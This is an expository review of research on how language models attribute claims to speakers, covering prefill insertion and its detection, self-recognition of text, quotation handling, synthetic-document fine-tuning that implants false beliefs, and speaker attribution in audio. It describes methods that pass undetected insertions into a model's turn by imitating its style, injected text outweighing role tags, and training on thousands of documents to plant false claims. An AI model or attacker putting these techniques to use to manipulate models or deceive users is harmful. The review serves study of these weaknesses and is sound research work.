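To treat a claim differently depending on who made it, a model needs some internal way to tell the speakers apart. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for one in Qwen3-32B. They wrote conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing eight fictional characters, each with a trait such as patience or bravery. They trained a probe to recover every character's trait from the activations at later points in the text.

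The probe contained several classifiers, called *slots*, and learned which one to use for each character at each point. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before. These two slots read largely unrelated directions, so the model could carry both characters' traits on a single token without mixing them up. A third slot recovered characters that the current speaker, whether user or assistant, had described earlier.

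Bogdan and Lindsey found no slot that always belonged to the user or always to the assistant. The model seems to represent something closer to "mentioned earlier by the current speaker" than "mentioned by the user". It would have to combine that with the current speaker's identity to work out who said something. However, characters described by the user remained readable for slightly longer. First-person descriptions made no detectable difference.

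These results are limited evidence about attribution. The slots for the current and previous characters also appeared when the user described everyone, so they track changes of subject rather than changes of speaker. The same-speaker slot varied between model families, and the pattern did not hold when one turn described several characters.

A model may also fail to use information that a probe can read. Bogdan and Lindsey gave a model lists of characters and altered the copy of one character's trait that it carried on the next character's tokens. This had almost no effect when they asked whether anyone in the list had that trait, although related tests showed that the model used such copies to work out who came next. A model might likewise use information about a speaker to decide how to reply, but not to answer a question about who said what.

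### When a tag can decide

Chen and colleagues measured how models responded to a claim but didn't ask them who had made it. Replies such as "the memory says X; that is incorrect" name a source, but the model could have copied the word "memory" from the label. The labels were also all false, because the researchers had written every copy of the claim, including the one in the model's reasoning. A model that believed the labels would respond to them and still be wrong about who wrote the claim.

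The wording in the arithmetic test also gave little evidence against the tags, since "5 × 16 = 96" could plausibly come from a user, a calculator, a memory file or the model. Prompt injections are harder because the planted text sounds like a user. In the role-probe experiments, a tool tag cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's odds in favour of the user about fivefold, but the user-like style still outweighed the tag. If the tag changed the odds by the same factor when the wording favoured neither role, the odds could move from about 2.2 to 1 for the user to 2.2 to 1 for the tool, and the tag would decide the outcome.

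A role tag can therefore have a large effect on behaviour in one test but fail to determine who the model thinks is speaking in another, even if the model gives the tag the same weight in both. Researchers could test this directly by writing the same false claim in the style of a user, a tool and the model's reasoning, putting each version under each role, and asking the model both to check the claim and to name its source.

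## Whether a model can tell its own earlier words from inserted ones

A developer can write the opening of an assistant's reply and have the model continue it, or insert a whole reply the model never gave. Text that someone else places in the model's turn is called a *prefill*. The wrong sums in the relabelling experiments were prefills in the model's reasoning.

A model cannot use the role tag to detect a prefill, because the inserted text sits inside a genuine assistant message. If anything, a model that reads the tag well should claim the text more readily. Li and colleagues showed 25 models identical messages under different roles. Seven said they had written a message if it was in the assistant's role and denied it otherwise, although the model need not have written it. In six models, the team then took the few internal directions along which the assistant's copy of a message differed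 most from the user's, and gave the assistant's copy the user's values. After this change, the models claimed the message at most 7% of the time. These models could tell which turns were theirs, but their answers did not depend on who had written the text.

That leaves the content. Because the token stream is the model's only record of what it said, it computes the same activations whether it generated a token or somebody typed it. The only clue is how likely the model was to write those tokens. Let p be the model's own probability for each token, and q the probability that whoever might have inserted the text would write it. The evidence then adds up over the passage:

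log odds(own : inserted) = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) / q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)]

If each of 30 tokens is 10% more probable under the model than under the inserter, the whole passage is about 17 times as probable under the model. If the inserter writes exactly as the model would, the two probabilities are equal for every token, and nothing in the text can reveal the insertion.

### Indie games or blockbusters

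Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They avoided contentious topics because a model that rejects a harmful prefill may be objecting to the content without noticing where it came from. They asked each model seven paraphrases of each of 1,527 either-or questions and kept only the questions on which it made the same choice every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the test.

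The researchers then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier turn. Text inserted into the reasoning or the answer broke off mid-sentence, and the model had to continue from there. Text inserted as an earlier turn was a complete reply, and the user then asked for one final answer. The inserted text was an argument either for the model's usual choice or for the alternative.

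In the main tests, the tested model had written the insertions itself, in a separate conversation where it was told which side to take. "Not me" was still the right answer, because the model had not produced that text in the current conversation. In the formula, p and q came from the same network under different instructions, which makes the test demanding.

### Flagging the text and drifting back

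Wang and colleagues measured *detection*, where the model says the inserted text is not its own, and *resistance*, where its reply moves away from the inserted view, whether or not it flags anything. To test detection, they waited until the model had replied, told it that someone might have tampered with its earlier words, and had it immediately answer "me" or "not me".

When the insertions argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of them, depending on where they were. It never flagged an untouched answer. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on inserted and untouched text, was therefore between 55% and 68%. A model that always said the text was its own would score 50%.

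| Where the text was inserted | Flagged | Flagged, but kept the inserted view | Not flagged, but left the inserted view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance were barely correlated (0.08) across all the models and conditions. A model can return to its usual view without attributing the inserted text to anyone. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus often answered the question afresh without commenting on its earlier reply. Opus resisted more often on questions where its preference was more stable, but it was no more likely to flag the text.

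The two measures diverged further on questions about ethics and the model's own conduct. Opus's resistance to text in its reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it blamed the question or treated the inserted view as its own mistake. In one case, it dismissed an inserted reply as its own "overthinking".

Detection depends heavily on how the researcher asks. When Opus could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on text inserted into its reasoning rose from 72% to 96% in one comparison. For earlier turns, it rose from near chance to around 70%, and a list of signs to look for had a similar effect. Scores fell everywhere when the question didn't mention tampering. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked 14 models only to continue conversations in which one turn had been replaced. Each model mentioned tampering in under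 1% of its continuations.

### What gives an insertion away

To separate style from opinion, the researchers had four other models rephrase the insertions while keeping their arguments. For Opus 4.5, a style other than its own multiplied the odds that it detected an insertion by 4.7, and an opinion contrary to its own multiplied them by 1.7. A contrary opinion multiplied the odds that it resisted the insertion by 32, while style made little difference. The two other Claude models also detected insertions mainly by style, but Gemini 3 Flash detected them by opinion, and style had no effect.

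Opus rarely detected insertions that imitated its writing more closely. When the model writing the insertions was first given five of Opus's genuine answers, Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for insertions in the reasoning, and to zero or nearly zero in the other two places. Opus flagged 93% of insertions rewritten in pirate dialect, while Qwen3 Coder flagged 0.1%, though such a style may also lead a model to play along.

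Opus's explanations don't reliably show what it relied on. For insertions in its reasoning, 97% of the explanations cited an odd structure, such as a visible thinking block, which Opus rarely writes for casual questions. Wang and colleagues had used a visible block because outsiders cannot insert text into Claude's hidden reasoning. But the untouched answers they print for this condition contain the same block, so its presence alone could not have distinguished inserted text from Opus's own. Opus also disowned a stated liking for chewy gummies, saying that it cannot taste, yet in an untouched answer it had preferred a ceramic mug partly for "the way it feels in your hands".

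Longer transcripts add cues that have nothing to do with writing style. The team showed models coding sessions and chats, some their own and some by other models. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on the coding sessions and 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. A fault in the testing software had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages that people viewing the transcript could not see. Opus could see them and sometimes gave them as its reason. Removing the tags changed Opus's attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points.

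Gemini models and GPT-5.2 also used success as a cue. They were more likely to say a coding session was theirs if it had solved the problem, and to say it wasn't if it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro said a successful session by Claude Sonnet 4.5 was its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 was instead biased toward answering "not me", which it did for almost every coding session, including most of its own successful ones. Its accuracy on coding sessions ranged from 53% to 86%, depending on how the question was worded.

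### Recognising a style as one's own

Earlier studies asked models to recognise their own writing outside the conversation that produced it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested models on pairs of news summaries. GPT-4 picked its own with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%.

The models did much worse when shown a single summary with no alternative to compare it to. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 labeled nearly every summary as their own, whereas GPT-4 put the probability that it had written its own summaries at only 4% on average. Panickssery and colleagues used the word "self" only in an empirical sense and did not claim that the models had any notion of themselves.

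*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that ten newer models could recognize their own writing. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so one that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time, and none did better. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what guessing would give. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing to those two families, much as Gemini linked successful code to itself.

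GPT-5 once ruled itself out as the author of a text on the mistaken grounds that GPT-5 did not exist yet. A model's pretraining data is mostly older than the model, so little of it can carry the model's name. Newer models can identify many human writers, but that also depends on having those writers' work in the training data.

A model might still recognise text as something it could have written. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B gave a probability of 85% to 88% to having written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero for human ones. But it gave similarly high probabilities for summaries by the base model, the version before chat tuning. When the chat model had written as a pirate, it gave a probability of only 5%, compared with 89% when it had written as a librarian. Across 22 such characters, the probability tended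 to be lower the further the character's internal representation was from the ordinary assistant's (r = −0.88). These results suggest that the model attributes text to itself when the text sounds like the assistant, even if a different network wrote it.

Models may not have even this much familiarity with their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four open models and told them it might have been changed. The models generally detected changes only slightly better than chance, and no better in their own reasoning than in another model's. They succeeded mostly by spotting anomalies. When told that someone had added one irrelevant step, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one test set, but the rates for a paraphrased or missing step were in the low single digits. Special knowledge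 of their own style should have helped them find the paraphrased steps.

### What the model was about to say

A model could also check a word against what it had been about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Claude models. Lindsey gave a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

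Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern that represents bread to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word, or adding the bread pattern after the inserted answer, did not have this effect. The model's judgment therefore depended on what it had represented before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most of the other Claude models. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

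Lindsey interprets the result as the model consulting an earlier intention. The added pattern may instead have changed what the model took the sentence to be about, so that "bread" looked like a sensible answer when it reconsidered the question. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model can do that and still associate the sentence with the wrong topic. He notes that recalling an intention and working the answer out again lie on a spectrum.

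G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked about the prefill. The model reported one. When they replaced its stored representation of the first question with one from a request to describe haggis, the report disappeared. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model must have compared the answer with the first question when they asked about the prefill.

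The replacement also changed the question that the model could look back at, so the report could have disappeared because the model simply checked whether the answer fitted the question. Such a check does not explain the original report as easily, because haggis is a good answer to "think of a food". The model must have had some expectation about which food it would choose.

Unless asked directly whether a word was inserted, models usually explain it some other way. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were writing. On average, every model became less certain about the words that followed, but under 0.1% of the replies said that a word had been substituted. One model apologised for "rowboat" as its own slip. Another treated "doormat", a word in its own turn, as a typo in the user's question, much as the coding agents attributed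 whole messages of their own to the user. A nonsensical word makes any text harder to continue, so the loss of certainty is not evidence that the models recognised the word as inserted. The replacements also continued while a model was trying to comment on them, which made a clear report difficult.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to treat their own text differently during chat tuning. G. and Lindsey measured *entropy*, or how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, as it read its own answers and other models' answers. Large chat models had lower entropy on their own text, while the base models tested showed almost no difference. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the difference appeared after the first stage of chat tuning, which used example conversations and did not train the model on its own output. At that stage, it appeared only for text in an assistant turn.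 Training on preferences between answers then extended it to text in a user turn and text with no role tags.

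## Quoted claims and claims the author asserts

A quotation puts another person's words into an author's text, much as a prefill puts words the model didn't write into its turn. Authors often quote a claim to disagree with it. The sentence "Only a fool would say the moon landings took place in a studio" contains a complete false claim, but its author rejects it.

A model may mistake a quoted claim for the author's own view when it reads the passage in a prompt. It may also learn the claim from its training data without learning that the author rejected it. Researchers can test for the first error by questioning the model with the passage in the prompt, and for the second by leaving the passage out after the model has trained on it.

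### Posts that quote what they reject

Someone who quotes a hateful slogan to answer it is mentioning the slogan rather than using it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could distinguish use from mention in *counterspeech*, meaning replies to hateful or false posts. They paired harmful posts with replies that repeated some of their wording. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words.

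They asked GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. They separately asked whether the text was hate speech or misinformation, which is the classification a moderation system makes. GPT-4 had the lowest average error rate on both questions.

| GPT-4's errors | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Took a mention for a use | 20.00% | 23.44% |
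| Took a use for a mention | 4.44% | 3.89% |
| Flagged counterspeech as harmful | 8.89% | 10.21% |
| Flagged it after a prompt taught the distinction | 1.55% | 4.18% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook fewer mentions for uses, but only because it leaned towards answering "mention". It labelled almost half of the real misinformation as mentions.

The prompt in the last row included definitions of use and mention, examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. With it, GPT-4 still caught nearly as many harmful posts (77.61% of the hate speech, down from 80.00%). So GPT-4 could already distinguish use from mention much better than it did by default. But part of the gain may instead come from the prompt's statement that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful.

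The two kinds of error went together. GPT-4 flagged 15.78% of the counterspeech that it had mistaken for use, and 4.54% of the rest. But it correctly left about 84% of the mislabelled posts unflagged, so asking a model directly about use and mention may understate how well it handles quotation in practice.

GPT-4 flagged 25.00% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 9.84% of those that did not, even though quotation marks are the standard structural cue for someone else's words. Judging by the percentages, only about 20 replies had quotation marks, and Gligorić and colleagues note that people tend to quote the harshest language verbatim. The marks may not have caused the higher rate, but they evidently did not offset the effect of the words inside them.

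A classifier can also do fairly well at this task without tracking who asserts what. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) includes a test on misogynistic posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Half of its 144 items used a slur and half condemned the slur, which the researchers masked throughout. The best of several simple word-based classifiers got 82% of the pairs right, using cues such as the Hindi for "wrong" or "don't say". Its errors were the opposite of GPT-4's. It flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 uses.

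### One sentence, two sets of beliefs

News reports are harder, because the author often takes no position on what a source says. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gives the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The author asserts that the company made this claim but does not commit to whether it is true.

Murzaku and Rambow had seven models read sentences and list each event, everyone with a view on it, and whether each of them presented it as true. They graded the lists with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses an entry or adds a wrong one. DeepSeek R1 scored 77.6 for the author's beliefs but only 25.3 for the beliefs of people and organisations in the text, and no other model scored higher on the second kind. They then sorted R1's 326 errors on these reported beliefs. The largest group, 123 errors, had the wrong source, often the author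 instead of the person quoted.

The strict scoring makes 25.3 look worse than it is. An answer had to match the human annotators' event, source and label, and the annotators followed odd conventions, such as marking only the word "Inc." as the source of a company's claim. Murzaku and Rambow used GPT-4o to convert the models' answers to these conventions, which may have added errors. Still, R1's tendency to name the author as the source is the error one would expect from a model that reads a claim correctly but loses track of who made it.

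Models may make a different mistake when the belief is the user's own. In the Stanford interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou discusses a study he led with Mirac Suzgun, which tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about knowledge, belief and fact. In Zou's example, a user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The right answer is 10%, but according to Zou, ChatGPT won't acknowledge the belief and explains that the idea is a myth. Newer models trained to reason also had trouble distinguishing beliefs from facts.

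In that example, the model may have correctly identified what the user believes but put correcting the user ahead of answering the question. That would be a fault in how it replies, whereas R1's wrong sources look like reading errors. The models in these tests are at least a year old, and current ones may do much better.

### Training a model to believe something false

To find out what a model retains from the text it was trained on, researchers need to control that text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with *synthetic-document fine-tuning*. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which some false claim is true. A language model then wrote and revised thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers trained a chat model on these documents by next-token prediction,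 as in pretraining.

Most experiments taught Llama 3.3 70B one false claim by training it on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims used varied in plausibility. The egregious ones contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The subtle ones took some expertise to reject, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The others were false accounts of events dated before or after the model's original training data ended.

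A model can repeat a claim without relying on it, so Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs that it had absorbed the claim. They trained a model on the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the real temperature is 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the claim, either by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Another model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or with the truth.

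The trained models usually applied the claims and defended them, except the egregious ones. Models that had only received a claim in their prompt often applied it too, but tended to abandon it when challenged. "Belief" here means applying a claim and defending it, with some support from probes. Even a probe designed to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements failed on the most plausible claims.

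Belief usually appeared only after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a few web pages quoting a false claim are unlikely to make a model adopt it in this way.

### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues then added a notice to the top of every document. The shortest said that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer notice also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Another said that the document was fake and came from "Makebelievistan".

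The notices weakened models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and identified the text as false. Slocum and colleagues could not tell whether the models failed to take the notice into account during training, or took it into account and learned the claim anyway.

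The apparent authority of a document made no clear difference either. Belief stayed about as strong whether the team rewrote documents to cite famous institutions, believable invented ones, or none. Other training can teach models to rely more on marked sources, but that effect did not appear here.

In one exception, the researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt set out the false story, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they later removed the system prompt, the model did not believe the story. Neither the conversation format nor the request to pretend was enough alone to produce this result. Notices placed in conversations without the request again weakened belief in only the egregious claims. The request, placed at the top of an ordinary document, prevented belief in egregious claims but only partly prevented belief in the others.

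Slocum and colleagues suspect that the request to pretend causes training to change whatever part of the network handles role-play, without changing the model's ordinary answers, but they did not test this.

A small, informal experiment by the LessWrong user gabeorosan, done as a follow-up, suggests that the kind of warning matters. gabeorosan fine-tuned a model on documents with different framings of about the same length. A plain statement that the document was false had little effect. The model's belief in the claim fell significantly when the framing credited the text to a well-known fiction author or included a credible expert's denial. gabeorosan guesses that models respond better to framings that resemble their earlier training data. This is plausible, since few web pages begin with a statement that they are false.

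### What the loss leaves open

The way training works may explain why the notices did so little. Suppose a document carries a notice and then says that cakes bake at 450°F. The loss rewards the model for giving "450" a high probability at that point. The model can do this by connecting 450°F with cakes in general, or only in documents that carry the notice. Every document on the subject carries the notice, so both solutions predict the training text equally well, and the loss doesn't require the model to store the claim together with its warning. The small networks that Edelman and colleagues trained were in a similar position with imitation markers, which never appeared in their later training.

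A simple calculation shows how the learning might divide. Let the model's log odds of writing 450 instead of 350 be

z = c + a + bD

where c is the value before training and D is 1 if the notice is present and 0 if it is not. The number a represents what the model learns about cakes in general, and b what it learns about cakes in documents with the notice. Both start at 0. If p is the probability of 450, the gradients of the loss are

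∂L/∂a = −(1 − p)

∂L/∂b = −(1 − p)D

Since D is 1 in every training document about cakes, the two gradients are always equal, so a and b grow by the same amount. Removing the notice therefore leaves half of the change.

How much that matters depends on how probable the model found the claim before training. If the model first gave the false temperature a probability of 10% and training raised this to 99%, the probability would still be 77% without the notice. If it started at 0.01% and rose to the same 99%, it would be 9% without the notice. This sketch matches the experiments, where notices protected the model against egregious claims but hardly at all against plausible ones.

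It wrongly predicts that a more prominent notice would help with plausible claims. With D = 2, for example, only a fifth of the change would remain, and the plausible claim would end at 30%. Slocum and colleagues found that their more conspicuous notices still did nothing against plausible claims. Perhaps the network barely uses the notice by the time it reaches the claim, several hundred tokens later, or perhaps two adjustable numbers are too few to represent a transformer.

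The same reasoning suggests why pretending is different. A chat model can already follow a request to pretend, so it would give "450" a high probability before any training on the false claim. The loss would be small, leaving little to learn. The longer notice also contained the false story but had no request to go along with it, which fits the role-play explanation. An easy check would be to compare the loss at the start of training with a notice and with a request to pretend.

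There is some evidence that training on the same documents can leave a model believing a claim either only in a particular context or in general. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to treat any claim inside a special tag as its own knowledge. They put a tag stating the claim before each synthetic document and computed the loss only on the document. At the lowest of three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step changes the network), the model believed the claims only when the tag was present. At the two higher rates, it also believed them without the tag. This setup is only loosely comparable to Slocum's notices, because a tag that states the claim lets the model copy much of what it has to predict.

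Their main result is that a model can also stop attributing a claim to its source while the source is still in the prompt. Before training, when Qwen3-8B went along with a tagged claim, it nearly always attributed the claim to the prompt. On simple questions, it acted on the claim without naming the prompt only 9% of the time. After training on documents about 10,000 false claims, it did so 86% of the time, even for claims it had never trained on. It also made up supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated. The training documents had stated every claim as plain fact and never mentioned the tag, so the model learned to do the same. Sutradhar and Roger intended this, but ordinary training text also contains many statements whose authors don't say where they learned them.

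### Why models know that Hogwarts is fictional

Language models correctly identify Hogwarts as fictional, even though their training data contains many sentences that treat it as a real school and hardly any of those sentences say that it is invented. Next-token prediction therefore does not always strip claims of their context.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found that well-known fiction in a prompt is also relatively harmless. They gave 21 models 100 statements that were neither true nor false in the real world, then asked whether an ordinary true statement was correct. Some of the 100 came from familiar fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The models often stopped accepting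 more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. The unfamiliar inventions generally did more damage than the familiar fiction, apparently because the models could already classify the familiar statements as fiction.

The most likely reason is that ordinary corpora contain many other texts about famous fiction. Reviews, encyclopedia entries, interviews with actors and lists of fictional schools all describe Hogwarts as part of a story. These texts do more than attach a warning to the novels, because when an encyclopedia says "Hogwarts is a fictional school", the model has to predict the word "fictional", so the loss directly rewards knowing it. In the calculation above, such texts are examples in which D is 0 and the false claim is wrong, so they push the value of a back down.

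The synthetic documents had no such opposition. All 40,000 were consistent with one another, and when Slocum and colleagues edited an early set for greater consistency, the model's belief in the claims became considerably stronger. gabeorosan's fiction framing also fits this explanation, because naming a famous novelist draws on what the model learned about that novelist's work from thousands of other texts.

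Models also recognise fiction that nobody has described, so independent descriptions cannot be the only source of this knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including made-up ones such as "orrenite" and the Ondari River. The original model separated these from real things well, perhaps because anything real and important enough to ask about would usually appear in its training data. Training on documents about a single false claim damaged this ability. If a model treats an unfamiliar name as a sign that something is invented, training on thousands of confident documents about something unfamiliar may teach it to stop doing so.

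Models probably treat the brain myth in Zou's example the way they treat Hogwarts. The 10% figure is all over the web, but many of the pages that repeat it were written to debunk it, and ChatGPT readily called it a myth. An obscure false claim that appears only in one group of like-minded sources has no such pages debunking it. The model may retain that claim but not who made it, even if every one of those sources came with a warning.

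None of these studies measured how much independent text it takes to stop a model from treating a false claim as true. A direct test would keep the 40,000 documents and their notices, and add a growing number of separate articles, without notices, that describe the claim as a hoax. If a few hundred articles were enough, builders of training corpora could protect attribution with little effort by including texts about where false claims came from alongside the claims themselves. If it took tens of thousands, this would be practical only for claims that are already famous.

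## Conversations with several speakers, in text and in sound

Role tags separate a user from the model and its tools, but several people can share the user role. A family may talk to one kitchen assistant, and a company may give a model the recording of a meeting. In both cases, the source of a statement is a particular person, whom the role tag doesn't identify.

Words alone often don't show who is speaking, since anyone in a meeting might say "I'll send it on Friday", but in a recording the voice is also evidence. Linking words to the people who said them is called *speaker attribution*. One step towards it is *diarisation*, which divides a recording into stretches by speaker 1, speaker 2 and so on, without knowing their names. A speech recogniser separately turns the sound into words, and software then joins the two results. The system in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*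 (2026) gives each word to the speaker whose stretch overlaps it most in time. This rule ignores meaning, so a slightly misplaced boundary can give the end of one person's sentence to the next speaker. Aronowitz, Kons and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Attributed Automatic Speech Recognition Using Speech Aware LLMs*, instead trained one model to write a transcript that includes tags such as "[Speaker 1]:", and found that this worked better than separate steps.

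The usual measure of transcription, the word error rate, ignores who spoke. A stricter measure, cpWER, compares the transcript speaker by speaker:

cpWER = min over π of Σₖ E(rₖ, h_π(k)) / Σₖ |rₖ|

Here rₖ is everything speaker *k* said, h_π(k) is everything the system credited to the matching speaker, and E counts missing, extra and wrong words. The minimum is over all ways π of matching the system's speakers to the real ones. Suppose Ann and Ben say ten words each, and the system gets every word right but credits four of Ann's to Ben. The word error rate is zero, but the cpWER is 40%, because four words are missing from Ann's speech and four are extra in Ben's.

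### What people said and who said it

*M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests the two kinds of understanding separately, using conversations of roughly one to three and a half minutes from dinner parties, business meetings, the television series *Friends* and a collection of recorded dialogues. One task asks for a detail from the conversation, such as an object or a place. The other asks whether the person who said one thing also said another, so guessing scores about 50%.

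Some models received a correct transcript divided by speaker, and others received the output of automatic diarisation and speech recognition.

| Transcript and model | Detail | Same speaker or not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 57.9% |
| Automatic, Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 56.2% |
| Correct, Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 54.1% |
| Automatic, Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 54.9% |
| Automatic, Mistral 24B | 80.7% | 65.4% |

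Correct transcripts helped models a great deal with the details but hardly helped them keep track of the speakers. Models given the recording itself did no better at tracking speakers, and the best of them, Qwen3-Omni, scored 57.6%.

Errors in processing audio cannot explain the scores on correct transcripts. The model only had to find two remarks and compare their speaker labels, and Mistral 24B did better with a faulty transcript than either small model did with a perfect one. The questions may be part of the problem, because they describe remarks in a way that can make them hard to find. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and people checked them. In *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) gave the same task to a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, with correct speaker labels. It scored only 65.3%, but got about 80% on two harder-looking tasks that also depended on speaker labels. Kwon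 and colleagues conclude that current models are largely incapable of reasoning about who is speaking, but their results don't justify such a broad claim.

### Changing the voice and keeping the words

A model that answers a question about a recording correctly may have recognised the voices, or it may have guessed from the meaning. If one person says they are hungry and somebody later asks for a sandwich, both remarks probably came from the same person. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates the two explanations.

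HEAR has 2,395 multiple-choice questions about 887 clips from meetings, broadcasts and everyday conversations, with four speakers per clip on average. Some questions test basic hearing, such as counting the speakers. Others require the model to match a remark to one of five voice samples. There are also reasoning questions, such as which of five remarks came from the same speaker as a given remark.

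Each reasoning question comes with two versions of the clip. In the second, a voice-cloning program has replaced one remark with the same words in another participant's voice. The transcript and the order of events stay the same, but the right answer changes. A model that ignores voices will give the same answer to both versions and get at least one wrong. The researchers kept a pair only if a speech recogniser transcribed the new remark without error and human listeners agreed it sounded like the intended person.

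The table shows five of the 20 models they tested. The last two columns are for questions about which remarks came from the same person.

| Model | Matched a remark to a voice | Right on the original clip | Right on both clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 60.3% | 80.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 45.0% | 71.4% | 17.3% |
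| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 26.1% | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| Guessing | 20.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% |

No model except the two Gemini models got both clips right more than 17.3% of the time. Qwen3-Omni Instruct could barely match a remark to a voice but was right about most of the original clips, so it must have relied largely on meaning.

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 3.8% of the original clips, so its accuracy on the altered ones was between 47.6% and 51.4%. It could use voices very well when a question was directly about them, but when the meaning of the words pointed to a different speaker than the voice did, it often relied on the meaning, much as chat models give content more weight than a role tag.

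Some of the drop could come from the cloning, since a copied voice may be harder to match than a real one even if people accept it. A good control would clone the remark in its original speaker's voice. If Gemini still scored about 96%, the drop would come from the conflict between voice and meaning.

### Training on swapped voices

Lee and colleagues also made a training set, CASH-60K, with about 60,000 questions on 5,242 real clips and 14,180 voice-swapped versions. The swapped versions serve as *hard negatives*, examples that closely resemble another example but have a different right answer. The words are identical in both, so the model can work out the right answer only from the voice.

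They trained Qwen3-Omni Instruct on this set by reinforcement learning, rewarding both its answer and the speaker-tagged transcript it had to write first. On the same-person questions, its score for getting both clips right rose from 8.6% to 70.8%. This was well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, although Gemini remained better on HEAR as a whole.

The swapped clips account for only part of the improvement. The original model got about 9% of all the reasoning pairs right. Training without the swapped clips raised this to 43%, and adding them raised it to 60%, though the comparison used only one training run for each version. Even natural recordings can therefore teach a model to use voices, as long as the training includes questions about who spoke.

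The tagged transcripts also mattered. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the model kept track of speakers with descriptions such as "high pitch" and sometimes confused one speaker with another. But asking the untrained model to write "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" did not help, since labels are useful only if the model can assign them to the right voices.

The gain carried over to three tests that were not in the training data. In one, two people state their preferences, and then a question like "What is my favourite city?" follows in one of their voices. The other two use dialogues from Chinese college entrance exams and a game in which players have to find a spy.

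| Test | Before training | Without swapped clips | With swapped clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preference | 61.3% | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| Exam dialogues | 65.6% | 78.5% | 88.2% |
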